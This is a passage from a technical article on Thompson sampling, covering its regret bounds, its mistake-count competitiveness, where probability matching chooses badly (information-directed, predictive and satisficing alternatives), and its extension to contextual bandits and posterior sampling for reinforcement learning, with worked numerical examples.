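Average regret is well below the entropy bound of 0.004. But if arm 2 is the good one, regret is about a hundred times the bound, because in 61% of those cases the decision-maker never tries arm 2.

The average regret does limit how common such problems can be. When success rates are fixed, a problem's expected regret is never negative, so at most a tenth of problems, weighted by the prior, can have an expected regret above ten times the average. With ten arms and 50,000 rounds, at most a tenth have an expected regret above 0.15 per round.

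Frequentist bounds make a different promise. They treat the success rates as fixed and unknown, and hold for every possible set of rates. The prior is then just a setting of the algorithm, and nobody has to believe it. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* proves two such bounds for independent uniform priors. If arm 1 is the best arm and arm *i* has a success rate lower by Δᵢ, the total regret is at most

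(1 + ε) Σᵢ Δᵢ log T / d(μᵢ, μ₁) + O(K/ε²)

for any ε between 0 and 1. Here μᵢ is the success rate of arm *i*, and d(μᵢ, μ₁) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with its rate and one with the best arm's. Up to the factor 1 + ε, the leading term matches a lower limit that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 for bandit algorithms in general.

The proof bounds the chance of pulling a worse arm by a multiple of the chance of pulling the best one, and shows that this multiple shrinks exponentially with the number of times the best arm has been pulled. It does not use the matching identity.

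With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the leading term is 4.9 log T, or about 53 over 50,000 rounds, while the information bound for two arms is 186. With rates of 0.501 and 0.5, the leading term is about 5,400, although pulling the worse arm in every round would give a regret of only 50. The second bound, of order √(KT log T), does not depend on the rates, so it also covers arms this close. According to *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025), this bound exceeds the best achievable worst case by a factor of order √(log T), and for Gaussian rewards the factor improves to √(log K).

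The example of the rare good arm is consistent with bounds of this type, which hold the problem fixed as the horizon grows. The decision-maker waits 999 rounds on average before trying arm 2, so its regret per round falls to about 0.01 at 50,000 rounds. But for any horizon, a prior that gives the good arm a small enough probability will keep the decision-maker from trying it in time.

Regret bounds that average over a prior can also imply worst-case bounds. Bubeck and colleagues use a minimax theorem to show that the smallest regret a single policy can guarantee against every sequence of losses equals the regret of the best policy for the least favourable prior. A bound that holds under every prior therefore proves that some policy has the same worst-case guarantee. They use this to settle, up to logarithmic factors, how fast regret must grow when the losses are convex functions on an interval,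 and *Multi-scale exploration of convex functions and bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck and Eldan, 2015) does the same for any number of dimensions. Both proofs show how to do well under any given prior, but they do not construct the policy with the worst-case guarantee or show that Thompson sampling with one particular prior has that guarantee.

A worst-case guarantee requires a carefully chosen prior. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) splits Thompson sampling's regret on a sequence into its regret under the prior and an excess. If the prior is hard enough and the excess on every sequence is at most of the same order as the regret under the prior, Thompson sampling achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

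### Counting mistakes

No real policy can match an oracle that knows the best arm from the start, because it has to use some rounds to find that arm. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) compare Thompson sampling with other policies that start from the same prior and see only the outcomes of their own pulls. They count a mistake whenever a policy pulls an arm other than the best one. Over any horizon, Thompson sampling's expected number of mistakes is at most twice that of any other policy. Guha and Munagala had conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two arms. An early version of GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, produced the general proof.

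With one round left, the factor of two has a short proof. Suppose the most promising arm has probability *q* of being the best. The best policy pulls that arm and is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. Thompson sampling is wrong with probability 1 minus the sum of the arms' squared probabilities of being the best. That sum is at least *q*², so Thompson sampling is wrong with probability at most 1 − *q*² = (1 − *q*)(1 + *q*) ≤ 2(1 − *q*). In round 4, the best policy is wrong with probability 0.30 and Thompson sampling with probability 0.42.

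With more rounds left, another policy might accept mistakes now in order to learn faster. Sellke and Valiant rule out a large advantage by working backwards from the last round. At each step they show that the best policy's expected mistakes are at least the sum of two quantities:

- half of Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake in the current round;
- the expected mistakes of the best policy in the remaining rounds if it first receives a free outcome from an arm chosen by probability matching.

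The free outcome stands for what Thompson sampling learns from its pull. To compare free outcomes from different arms, the proof has one policy imitate another. A policy with a free outcome from arm 2 can pull arm 1, then follow a policy that received arm 1's outcome for free, using its stored outcome when that policy first pulls arm 2. The two policies then make the same pulls except for one. The last step swaps the arms that the policy never pulled between the true problem and an independent posterior sample. Those arms have the same distribution in both, so the swap leaves all probabilities unchanged.

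The example of the rare good arm shows that the factor cannot be smaller. Over 5,000 rounds, the policy with the fewest expected mistakes tries arm 2 immediately and makes 0.999 mistakes on average. Thompson sampling averages 1.98. About half of that comes from the single failed trial of arm 2 in the common problem, and the other half from the rounds before the first trial of arm 2 in the rare one.

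The theorem needs a correct prior, independent arms, and arms that change only when someone pulls them. Within those limits, the best arm can be the one that scores highest on any fixed measure, such as the most or least variable arm, and an arm's outcomes can depend on each other in any way. For example, the theorem covers the arm with exactly two successes in four entries if each pull reveals one of the entries at random. The result also holds when early rounds count for more than later ones, or when the horizon is random and independent of the arms. The theorem doesn't cover arms that drift while nobody pulls them or arms that share a common cause, but the information bound covers both.

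The factor of two does not carry over to regret, because a mistake counts the same whether the arms differ by 0.001 or by 0.9. A policy that aims for the highest reward may sensibly ignore a tiny difference between two arms, and the factor of two does not bound how far Thompson sampling falls short of such a policy.

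## When probability matching chooses badly

The regret bounds limit how much Thompson sampling can lose, but they do not show that copying the oracle's distribution is a rational way to choose, and there is a standard argument from Bayesian decision theory that it is not.

### The argument against choosing at random

The argument has three premises.

1. Given the history, each arm has a value, which is its predicted reward now plus the expected reward of playing as well as possible in all later rounds.
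2. A decision-maker that picks an arm at random expects the average of these values, weighted by its probabilities of picking each arm.
3. A weighted average is never higher than the highest of the numbers in it.

So pulling the arm with the highest value is at least as good as any random choice. One can find this arm for every possible history by working backwards from the last round. The resulting plan is deterministic, and no other policy does better on average. This assumes that the outcome table doesn't react to the decision-maker. Random choice can help against an opponent who tries to predict the next pull.

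Thompson sampling falls well short of the best plan on short horizons. With two arms, uniform priors and four rounds, the best plan averages 2.28 successes, Thompson sampling averages 2.14, and pulling arms at random averages 2.00. Thompson sampling therefore achieves only about half of the best plan's improvement over random pulls.

### What the best plan costs

The backward calculation is infeasible in most problems. With rewards of 0 and 1, it has to cover every combination of successes and failures on each arm. Two arms and up to 100 pulls give about 4.6 million combinations, which a computer handles easily, but ten arms give about 3 × 10²². Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, say that computing or even storing the best plan is generally infeasible. Thompson sampling needs only one draw per arm in each round, and its regret bound still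 holds.

If the arms are independent and rewards are discounted, so that later ones count for less, the best plan gives each arm a score that depends on that arm alone, called the Gittins index (1979), and pulls the arm with the highest score. This plan is best only for discounted rewards. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) cites a 1974 result that the plan eventually settles on a single arm, which may be the wrong one. Its undiscounted regret can then grow in proportion to the horizon.

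The argument also allows the best plan to depend on how many rounds remain. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* shows why this matters. Suppose we know that arm 1 succeeds half the time, while arm 2 succeeds either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. Consider a deterministic rule that looks only at the posterior. If it pulls arm 1 once, it learns nothing, so the posterior stays the same and it pulls arm 1 forever. If it never pulls arm 1, it stays with arm 2 even when arm 2 is worse. Either way, there is a prior under which its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The best plan avoids this by adjusting to the number of rounds left. A randomized rule avoids it without tracking that number, because it will eventually try arm 2 again.

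Qu and colleagues make this defence of randomness precise. They square the expected loss of each round and sum the squares over infinitely many rounds. Total regret over *T* rounds is at most the square root of the product of *T* and this sum, which is finite for Thompson sampling. The second premise fails for this objective because the square of an average loss is smaller than the average of the squared losses when the losses differ. The rule that minimises the sum is therefore usually random.

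It does not match probabilities, though. Suppose one arm always pays 0, and the decision-maker's posterior for the other arm's mean reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The two rules pull the uncertain arm with these probabilities:

| Predicted reward of the uncertain arm | Thompson sampling | Squared-regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.42 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
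| −2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

When exploring gives up no expected reward, as in the first line, the squared-regret rule always explores, while Thompson sampling explores half the time. When exploring gives up a lot of expected reward, the squared-regret rule explores less than Thompson sampling. The squared-regret rule had substantially lower regret in simulations of this problem.

Making Thompson sampling a little bolder or more cautious is not enough to close the gap. Qu and colleagues consider rules whose expected loss in each round is a fixed multiple of Thompson sampling's, as far as the arms allow. For every multiple other than 1, there is a prior under which the rule permanently commits to one arm even though the other may be better. In round 4 of the two-arm example, Thompson sampling's expected loss is 0.117, so for a rule with half that loss the target is 0.058. Even pulling arm 2 with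 certainty has an expected loss of 0.067 against an oracle that knows the rates, so the halved rule becomes greedy.

Randomness is therefore defensible in a rule that ignores the time step, but the oracle's probabilities are often the wrong ones to use because they depend only on how likely each arm is to be the best. Qu and colleagues give an example in which arm 1's mean reward is estimated at 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and arm 2's at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Pulling arm 1 has the higher expected reward and would provide much more information. Thompson sampling still pulls arm 2 about 42% of the time, because that is the probability that arm 2 is better.

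### The last round

In round 4, the predicted reward is 1/2 for arm 1 and 2/3 for arm 2. No later round can use what the pull reveals, so the best choice is arm 2. Thompson sampling with success rates pulls arm 1 with probability 0.30 and gives up 1/6 each time, for an average loss of 0.05. Sampling completions of the four-column table also pulls arm 1, with probability 0.23 if a fair coin breaks ties, for an average loss of about 0.04.

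Arm 2 is also the more informative arm here. Its next outcome would lower the entropy of the oracle action by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.024 for arm 1.

The waste is small near the end of a long horizon, because by then one arm usually has most of the posterior probability of being best. It matters most when the horizon is short or there are many arms. With 1,000 arms, uniform priors and 100 rounds, an arm that succeeded on its only pull has a 0.002 probability of being better than all 999 untried arms. Thompson sampling therefore keeps trying new arms and averages barely more than half a success per round.

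Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, respond by aiming for an arm that is good enough instead of the best one. The oracle map could, for example, return the lowest-numbered arm whose success rate is at least 0.9. Sampling then pulls arm 1 with probability 0.10 at the start, 0.01 after a single failure, and 0.69 after ten straight successes, so it soon pulls a good arm repeatedly. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) extends the approach to problems where the decision-maker must also generalise from one arm to others.

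### Charging the oracle for foresight

Information relaxation, the method behind Min and colleagues' penalties, is a more general repair. In each round the decision-maker does the following.

1. Draw a success rate for each arm from the posterior, and then all the rewards that the arm's future pulls would give.
2. Find the sequence of pulls that would earn the most in this imagined future, after paying a penalty in each round for the use of foresight.
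3. Make the first pull in that sequence and discard the rest.

Since the penalty averages zero for anyone without foresight, an oracle could follow the best plan and pay nothing on average, so its expected payoff is at least as high as the best plan's. The less an oracle can gain beyond that, the better its penalty has removed the benefit of foresight. In round 4, three penalties give these results:

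| Penalty for a pull | Chance of pulling arm 2 | Oracle's expected payoff | Decision-maker's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.597 |
| Reward minus the arm's true rate | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.617 |
| Ideal penalty | 1 | 0.67 | 0.667 |

Without a penalty, the oracle knows every outcome in advance. The second penalty gives Thompson sampling, whose oracle still knows the true rates. The ideal penalty removes that knowledge too, so the oracle's payoff falls to what the best plan can earn without it.

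The ideal penalty works for any number of rounds. Let V be the expected reward of the best plan from the current state of knowledge onwards, and let Q(a) be the value of pulling arm *a*, as in the first premise above. The penalty has two parts. The first is the reward minus its prediction. The second is V after the outcome minus what one would have expected V to be before seeing it. After paying both, an oracle that pulls arm *a* keeps Q(a) minus the value of V in the next round. When we add this up over the rounds and regroup the terms, the oracle's total is

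V(start) − Σₜ [Vₜ − Qₜ(aₜ)],

where Vₜ is the best plan's value at the start of round *t*. Each bracket is the expected loss from pulling aₜ instead of the best arm, so it is never negative. The oracle makes every bracket zero by following the best plan, whatever future the decision-maker has drawn. The randomness of the draw then no longer affects the choice, apart from ties.

Since V is usually impossible to compute, Min and colleagues propose penalties between Thompson sampling's and the ideal one. The simplest resulting policy simulates a limited number of outcomes per arm. It earns 2.22 successes in the four-round example and closes about 60% of the gap between Thompson sampling and the best plan. Under another penalty, the oracle's reward for each pull is only the estimate that its earlier pulls would have produced. The oracle must then decide how to divide the remaining pulls among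 the arms, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of arms times *T*², where *T* is the number of rounds. With a still stricter penalty, the number of steps grows like *T* to the power of the number of arms.

Min and colleagues tested several of these policies on five arms with very different amounts of noise. One pull of the least noisy arm was enough to estimate its mean reward to within about 0.1, while the noisiest arm needed 10,000 pulls. Thompson sampling does not account for this difference. Stricter penalties lowered regret but required more computation.

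The penalties also provide a better benchmark than ordinary regret. After 500 rounds, a related policy had earned 88% of what an oracle that knows the true means would earn, but 94% of what an oracle would earn under the penalty that divides up the pulls. At least half of its apparent shortfall was therefore reward that no policy could have collected.

### An action that cannot be the best

Suppose that exactly one of 100 arms gives a reward of 1 every time and the others give nothing, with each arm equally likely to be the good one. Another action always gives no reward but reveals which arm is good. This action has probability zero of being the best one, so probability matching never takes it. The decision-maker instead tries the arms one by one and wastes 49.5 rounds on average before finding the good arm. Taking the revealing action first wastes one round.

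The regret bound still holds, but it allows a loss of about 480 over 1,000 rounds, so it does not distinguish these two rules. The example comes from *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*. Russo and colleagues repeat it in their tutorial, where the extra action gives a small reward whose size identifies the good arm.

Two less contrived examples show the same weakness. In one, the reward depends on which of 64 components is active. The decision-maker can test any set of components, and the reward for a successful test is one divided by the size of the set. Every set of remaining candidates has the same expected reward, so testing half of them sacrifices no expected reward and finds the active component in six rounds. A decision-maker who knew the active component would test it alone. Thompson sampling therefore tests one component at a time and may fail 63 times before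 identifying the active one.

In the other example, a shop recommends ten products at a time to a customer whose type is unknown. If the shop knew the type, it would recommend only products for that type, so Thompson sampling offers ten products of the same type in every round. The shop could instead test ten types at once by offering one product for each. If there are 100 types and customers reliably pick a product of their own type, the shop would then find the customer's type in at most ten rounds.

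Russo and Van Roy's remedy, information-directed sampling, chooses the action probabilities in each round that minimise the information ratio from their regret proof. With 100 arms, the ratio is 17.5 for a first pull of an ordinary arm and 0.22 for the revealing action, so the rule takes the revealing action. The minimum can always be reached by randomising between at most two actions, which makes the minimisation manageable.

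### Facts that soon expire

Information loses its value if the arms change before the decision-maker can use it. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, give an example with two coins, each of which gives a reward of 1 for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but in each round there is a 99% chance that a new coin, drawn the same way, replaces it.

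One toss reveals the second coin's face, but that coin is almost certainly gone by the next round, so the best policy always tosses the first coin and earns 0.99 per round. Thompson sampling draws a face for the current second coin. About half the time it draws heads and tosses that coin, because 1 is more than 0.99, so it earns at most 0.75 per round. With many such coins, of which only 1% land heads, it earns at most 0.02 per round, because at least one of its draws is almost certain to be heads. Liu and colleagues prove that in some problems Thompson sampling earns almost nothing although another policy earns nearly the maximum.

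The fault here is in the oracle, which returns the best coin for the current round; the sampling is correct. An oracle that returns the best row of a long table would always choose the first coin, but it does badly when a coin remains available long enough to be worth discovering.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, predictive sampling, uses an oracle that knows all the outcomes of later rounds but not those of the current one. The decision-maker samples those later outcomes from the posterior, forecasts the current column as if they were real, and pulls the arm with the highest forecast. For the second coin, even a sampled future of all heads raises the forecast only from 0.50 to about 0.51, so the decision-maker always tosses the first coin. If a new coin arrived only once in 100 rounds on average, a sampled head in the next round would raise the forecast to 0.995, and the decision-maker would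 start with the second coin half the time.

When the rounds are exchangeable, an endless future reveals each arm's reward distribution, so predictive sampling and Thompson sampling are the same rule. They differ when the arms drift. Liu and colleagues study arms whose mean rewards move randomly around a long-run average, with a fixed share of each deviation carrying over to the next round. For such arms, the two rules draw from distributions with the same centre, but predictive sampling's distribution is narrower. For an arm that nobody has pulled, with a variance of 1 for both the mean reward and the noise, the ratio of the two variances is:

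| Share of a deviation that carries over | Predictive sampling's variance as a share of Thompson sampling's |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 86% |

In simulations with two drifting arms, predictive sampling earned more reward than Thompson sampling at every carry-over rate Liu and colleagues tried. It also beat several policies that handle change by discarding or discounting old data. The regret bound for predictive sampling resembles the earlier one, but replaces the entropy of the oracle action with the total new information about later rounds that arrives over time. In a changing environment this total usually grows with the number of rounds, so the bound does too. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a second coin like the one above, the bound implies that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling when the chance of replacement exceeds 0.85.

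Predictive sampling only partly fixes the problem. Liu and colleagues describe an arm that always gives a reward equal to its current mean, which changes at regular intervals. A single imagined outcome from the next round then reveals the current mean, whether it will last two rounds or 200. In most rounds, predictive sampling therefore explores this arm as much as Thompson sampling does, however soon the mean will change. Predictive sampling would also never take the revealing action, because that action's own reward doesn't look high in any imagined future.

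Faster change can be a reason to explore more. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies arms whose mean rewards follow a random walk, so changes in the mean last. It compares an arm with a fixed salary that the decision-maker could take instead. The bonus for exploring the arm should increase with its drift and decrease with the noise in its outcomes. Thompson sampling explores more as either increases, because both widen the posterior. With coins that someone replaces almost every round, faster change is a reason to explore less, because today's mean doesn't help to predict later ones as it does in a random walk.

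Piray also derives a simple formula for the bonus. In simulations, it matched or beat Thompson sampling, predictive sampling and information-directed sampling, and was statistically tied with the best plan wherever Piray could compute it. Computing the best plan for arms that change while nobody pulls them is generally even harder than for ordinary bandits.

### Exploring for the future best arms

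Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, combine the two ideas of valuing information directly and of looking ahead. In each round their rule chooses probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σₐ π(a) m(a) + σ √(2K Σₐ π(a) J(a)).

Here m(a) is the predicted reward of arm *a*, and J(a) is the information its outcome would give about the whole list of best arms in later rounds. K is the number of arms, and σ measures how widely rewards vary and equals 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. In the last round J(a) is zero for every arm, so the rule takes the arm with the highest predicted reward. The rule also takes the revealing action among the 100 arms.

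Song and colleagues prove a regret bound twice as large as the corresponding one for Thompson sampling in changing environments. The bound therefore doesn't show that the rule improves on Thompson sampling, and the argument for it relies on examples.

In one example, each round is equally likely to be one of two types, chosen at random. The two arms have success rates of 0.4 and 0.2 in the first type and 0.3 and 0.4 in the second. What happens in one round doesn't help in the next. The new rule always pulls arm 1 and earns 0.35 per round on average, the most possible without foresight. Thompson sampling pulls each arm half the time and earns 0.325, and information-directed sampling earns 0.329. Predictive sampling would also earn 0.35, because no imagined future changes its forecasts.

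In a second example, the decision-maker must look ahead and also give up some immediate reward to gain information. There are six arms and 100 rounds, and all the mean rewards change after round 50. Arm 6 is never the best during the first half, but its mean reward reveals which arm will have six times the mean reward of the others in the second half. Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling target only the current best arm, so neither rule favors exploring arm 6. Song and colleagues' rule pulls it early on, which leads to somewhat more regret in the first half and almost none in the second.

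The exact rule takes a lot of computation because the number of possible lists of future best arms grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Song and colleagues approximate it by training a neural network on simulated problems to forecast the next few best arms. They tested the network on 50 independent pairs of rounds with three arms. In the first round of each pair, either arm 1 or arm 2 gives a reward of 1 and arm 3 gives at most 1/2, but arm 3's reward reveals which arm will give 1 in the second round. The network learned to pull arm 3 and then the right arm, which earns 1.31 per pair on average. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 3 in the first round and chooses without that information in the second, so it earns 0.83.

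The bonus does not depend on how many rounds remain to use the information, which can lower the total reward. Suppose that arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.9, and that arm 2 gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. With two rounds left, staying with arm 1 gives a total of 1.8, while trying arm 2 first gives an expected total of 0.5 + (1 + 0.9)/2 = 1.45. The bonus for arm 2 is ½ √(4 log 2) = 0.83, which exceeds the difference of 0.4 in predicted reward, so the rule always tries arm 2. Its expected total is therefore lower than the 1.53 from Thompson sampling, the rule it is meant to improve.

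### What psychologists call probability matching

In psychology, "probability matching" is a name for a habit that people show in guessing games. Suppose a light appears on the left in 70% of trials and on the right in 30%, in random order, and the players know these odds. Someone who always guesses left is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left in about 70% of trials and right in the rest, so they are right only

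0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. Thompson sampling also picks the better arm with probability 0.58 in round 4, and the arithmetic is the same. But the 0.70 in the bandit is a belief about which arm is better, and further pulls will move it towards 0 or 1. The 70% in the guessing game is the frequency of the light itself, and it stays at 70% however long the game lasts. The guessers are copying the clairvoyant oracle, which knows where the next light will appear.

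Thompson sampling would play the guessing game differently. If the odds are known, it always guesses left, because left is certain to be the more frequent side. If they are unknown, it draws a frequency for the left side from its posterior and guesses left if the draw exceeds 1/2. With a uniform prior, it guesses left with probability 0.89 after seeing 7 lights out of 10 on the left, and with probability above 0.999 after 70 out of 100. The player sees the light whichever side they guess, so a guess never brings extra information, and the best plan is to guess the side that has been more frequent so far. Thompson sampling's occasional guesses of the other side therefore only lower the expected number of correct guesses, as exploring does in the last round of a bandit, but they become rarer as the evidence grows.

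## From bandits to decisions with contexts and states

The matching proof needs only an exact posterior sample of the missing data and one fixed oracle map for both the sample and the truth. It does not depend on the rows and columns of the outcome table, so it still holds when a different visitor arrives in each round, or when the decision-maker's actions change the situation it faces next. The designer does have to change the oracle map, so that it returns a whole policy, and the schedule for drawing new samples. The regret bounds also need new arguments.

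### Contexts

In a contextual bandit, the decision-maker sees features of each visitor, the context Xₜ, before choosing an arm. In this setting, the oracle map of Zhang and colleagues returns a fitted policy instead of a single arm. In each round, their algorithm draws a completion, fits a policy to it and pulls the arm that the policy assigns to the current visitor.

The match is now between policies. Given the history, the fitted policy has the same distribution as the policy that the true data would produce. Suppose that visitors come either by phone or by computer, and that the four possible policies have these posterior probabilities:

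| Arm for phone visitors | Arm for computer visitors | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The algorithm draws each policy with the probability in the last column. A phone visitor therefore gets arm 2 with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and a computer visitor gets it with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. These are also the posterior probabilities that the oracle policy gives those visitors arm 2.

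A completion has to include the contexts of future visitors, because the fitted policy depends on who they are. Zhang and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the distribution of contexts, which a website can often estimate from past visitors even if it has no record of what they clicked. They also assume that past outcomes do not affect who comes next, and that the order of the visitors carries no information.

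### The regret bound with contexts

Regret now compares the decision-maker's reward with what the oracle policy would have earned from the same visitors. With an exact model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the regret per round is at most

Δ ≤ √(K H(π*(X₁), …, π*(X_T) | Z, X₁, …, X_T) / (2T)).

K is the number of arms, and Z is any information available in advance, such as the text of the articles. H is the entropy of the list of arms that the oracle policy would assign to the T visitors.

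The information argument for ordinary bandits needed an unknown that stays the same in every round. The best arm now changes with the visitor, but the list of best arms for each kind of visitor stays the same. The best arm for the current visitor is one entry in that list, so anything an outcome reveals about the entry is also information about the list. The total information gained about the list cannot exceed its entropy.

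This entropy depends on how flexible the policies are. Suppose there are two arms and the context is a number between 0 and 1. If the policies can assign arms to visitors in any way, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists for 1,000 different visitors. The entropy can then be as large as 1,000 log 2, which gives a nearly useless bound of 0.83 per round. If instead every policy gives arm 2 to visitors above some threshold and arm 1 to the rest, only 1,001 lists are possible, one for each position of the threshold among the visitors. The entropy is then at most log 1,001 = 6.9, and the bound is 0.083. With no contexts and one best arm, it would be 0.026.

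The threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, so its entropy is infinite. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier bound that depends on the entropy of the whole policy and so would give no useful limit here. Their bound depends only on the policy's choices for the visitors who come.

For two arms, the VC dimension generalizes this count. It is the largest number of contexts to which policies in the class can assign the two arms in every possible way. Threshold policies have VC dimension 1, since no threshold gives arm 2 to the lower of two visitors and arm 1 to the higher. A class of linear policies with *d* features has VC dimension *d* + 1. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension *v* produces at most (e*T*/*v*)^*v* lists for *T* visitors, where e ≈ 2.718, so the entropy grows only like *v* log *T*. With five features, the regret bound is 0.19 per round for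 1,000 visitors and 0.035 for 50,000. This is a worst-case count, and the entropy and the regret bound are much smaller if the article texts make most lists implausible from the start.

### States

One visitor's features do not depend on what the site showed another visitor. But if the site shows the same person one page after another, each page affects what that person does next. A Markov decision process describes problems of this kind. The decision-maker, called an agent, is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well in such a process.

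Zhang and colleagues leave this extension to future work, but the outcome table extends easily to one row for each state-action pair. The *n*th entry in a row contains the reward and next state the agent would get the *n*th time it took that action in that state. The missing data then include transitions as well as rewards. The agent's past choices still cancel from Bayes' rule, because each depended only on entries it had already seen. If the agent draws a posterior sample of this table and applies an oracle map that returns a policy, its policy matches the oracle policy in distribution.

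### Keeping foresight out of the oracle

States make the clairvoyant oracle harder to avoid. Suppose an agent can either take a sure reward of 0.6 or move to a second state, where it calls a fair coin toss and gets 1 for a correct call. Either call is correct with probability 0.5, so the agent should take the 0.6.

A clairvoyant oracle reads the result of the toss in the table, so it always guesses and earns 1. The sampling agent imagines a toss, sees that the right call would earn 1, moves to the second state and makes that call. The real toss agrees with the imagined one half the time, so the agent earns 0.5 on average. Its choices have the same distribution as the oracle's, and more experience won't help, since it already knows that the coin is fair.

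Requiring the oracle to return a rule from states to actions is not enough to prevent this. "Call heads" is such a rule, and in a table that contains a single toss, either "call heads" or "call tails" scores 1. The map must also judge each policy by its average over many tosses. Suppose that the oracle picks the better of the two fixed calls on the completed tosses, and guesses only if that call would win more than 60% of the time:

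| Tosses in the completed table | Chance that the agent guesses | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.566 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.596 |

As its rows get longer, the completed table reveals the transition probabilities but nothing about any particular toss. An agent can also draw those probabilities directly from their posterior and then calculate the best policy for them.

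### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

Malcolm Strens proposed this in 2000 under the name Bayesian dynamic programming. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) named it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and gave the first guarantee on its regret. In their setting, the process restarts after every episode of fixed length *L*. In each episode the agent does the following.

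1. Draw one complete Markov decision process, with all its rewards and transition probabilities, from the posterior given the history.
2. Calculate the policy that is best for the drawn process. The policy may depend on the state and on how many steps of the episode remain.
3. Follow this policy until the episode ends, and add what happened to the history.

With finitely many states, the posterior can be as simple as the urns in the two-arm example. Each state-action pair has an urn with one colour for each possible next state, and each observed transition from that pair adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn.

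The analysis starts from what Osband and colleagues call the posterior sampling lemma. Let M* be the true process and Mₖ the one that the agent draws at the start of episode *k*. For any function *g* that the history determines,

E[g(M*) | history] = E[g(Mₖ) | history].

This is the matching argument again, stated for averages. To use it, let V(μ, M) be the expected reward of an episode under policy μ in process M. Let μ* be the best policy for M* and μₖ the best policy for Mₖ. The expected regret of the episode is V(μ*, M*) − V(μₖ, M*), which splits into two parts:

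[V(μ*, M*) − V(μₖ, Mₖ)] + [V(μₖ, Mₖ) − V(μₖ, M*)].

The first bracket is the difference between the best achievable reward in the true process and in the drawn one. Both are the same function of a process, so by the lemma the bracket averages zero. The second bracket is the difference between what the agent's own policy earns in the drawn process and in the true one. It doesn't involve the unknown policy μ*, and the agent collects data on its own policy by following it.

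Osband and colleagues then express the second bracket as a sum of one-step forecasting errors at the states the agent visits. After *n* visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is of order √(S/*n*), where S is the number of states. A transition can affect at most the reward of one episode, so the error adds at most about L√(S/*n*) to the regret. Summed over *n* visits, this gives a multiple of L√S × √*n*. With K actions there are SK pairs, whose visits add up to the total number of steps *T*, and the sum over pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly. The total regret is then at most of order L√S × √(SKT) = LS√(KT), apart from logarithmic factors.

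The bound holds for any prior over processes, provided that the true process comes from that prior. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, reduced the factor S to √S. They also conjecture a still smaller bound, which could not be improved further. For ten-step episodes, 100 states, four actions and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the three are:

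| | Order of the total regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | LS√(KT) | 2,000,000 |
| Osband and Van Roy | L√(SKT) | 200,000 |
| Conjecture | √(LSKT) | 63,000 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1,000,000 in a million steps, so the first bound is uninformative here. The second guarantees a loss of at most about 0.2 per step.

Most earlier algorithms with guarantees explored through optimism, acting as if the most favourable process plausible given the data were true. Osband and Van Roy prove that whenever the standard argument gives a regret bound for an optimistic algorithm, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that bound. PSRL can also do much better, because practical optimistic algorithms add a margin for error to each state separately. Suppose an episode leads at random to one of 100 states, each with its own unknown reward,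 and the agent has seen 1,000 episodes. Each reward estimate rests on about ten visits, so its margin is of order 1/√10, or 0.3. Adding this margin to every state raises the estimated value of the episode by 0.3. In a posterior sample, some rewards are too high and others too low, so their average is off by only about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Optimistic algorithms therefore explore for much longer than they need to.

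PSRL requires the agent to sample whole decision processes from a posterior, which has mostly restricted it to problems with few states. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) replaces the exact calculations with calls to large language models and reports that the agent keeps PSRL's ability to explore. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, recommend basing language agents on established algorithms more generally. PSRL's regret bounds do not carry over to agents that sample with a language model, because those samples are not guaranteed to come from the correct posterior.

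### How long to keep a sample

In a bandit, the decision-maker must draw a new sample in every round, because an old sample does not reflect the latest outcome. PSRL instead keeps one sample for a whole episode. A ten-step chain, adapted from an example in Ortega and Braun's *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), shows why.

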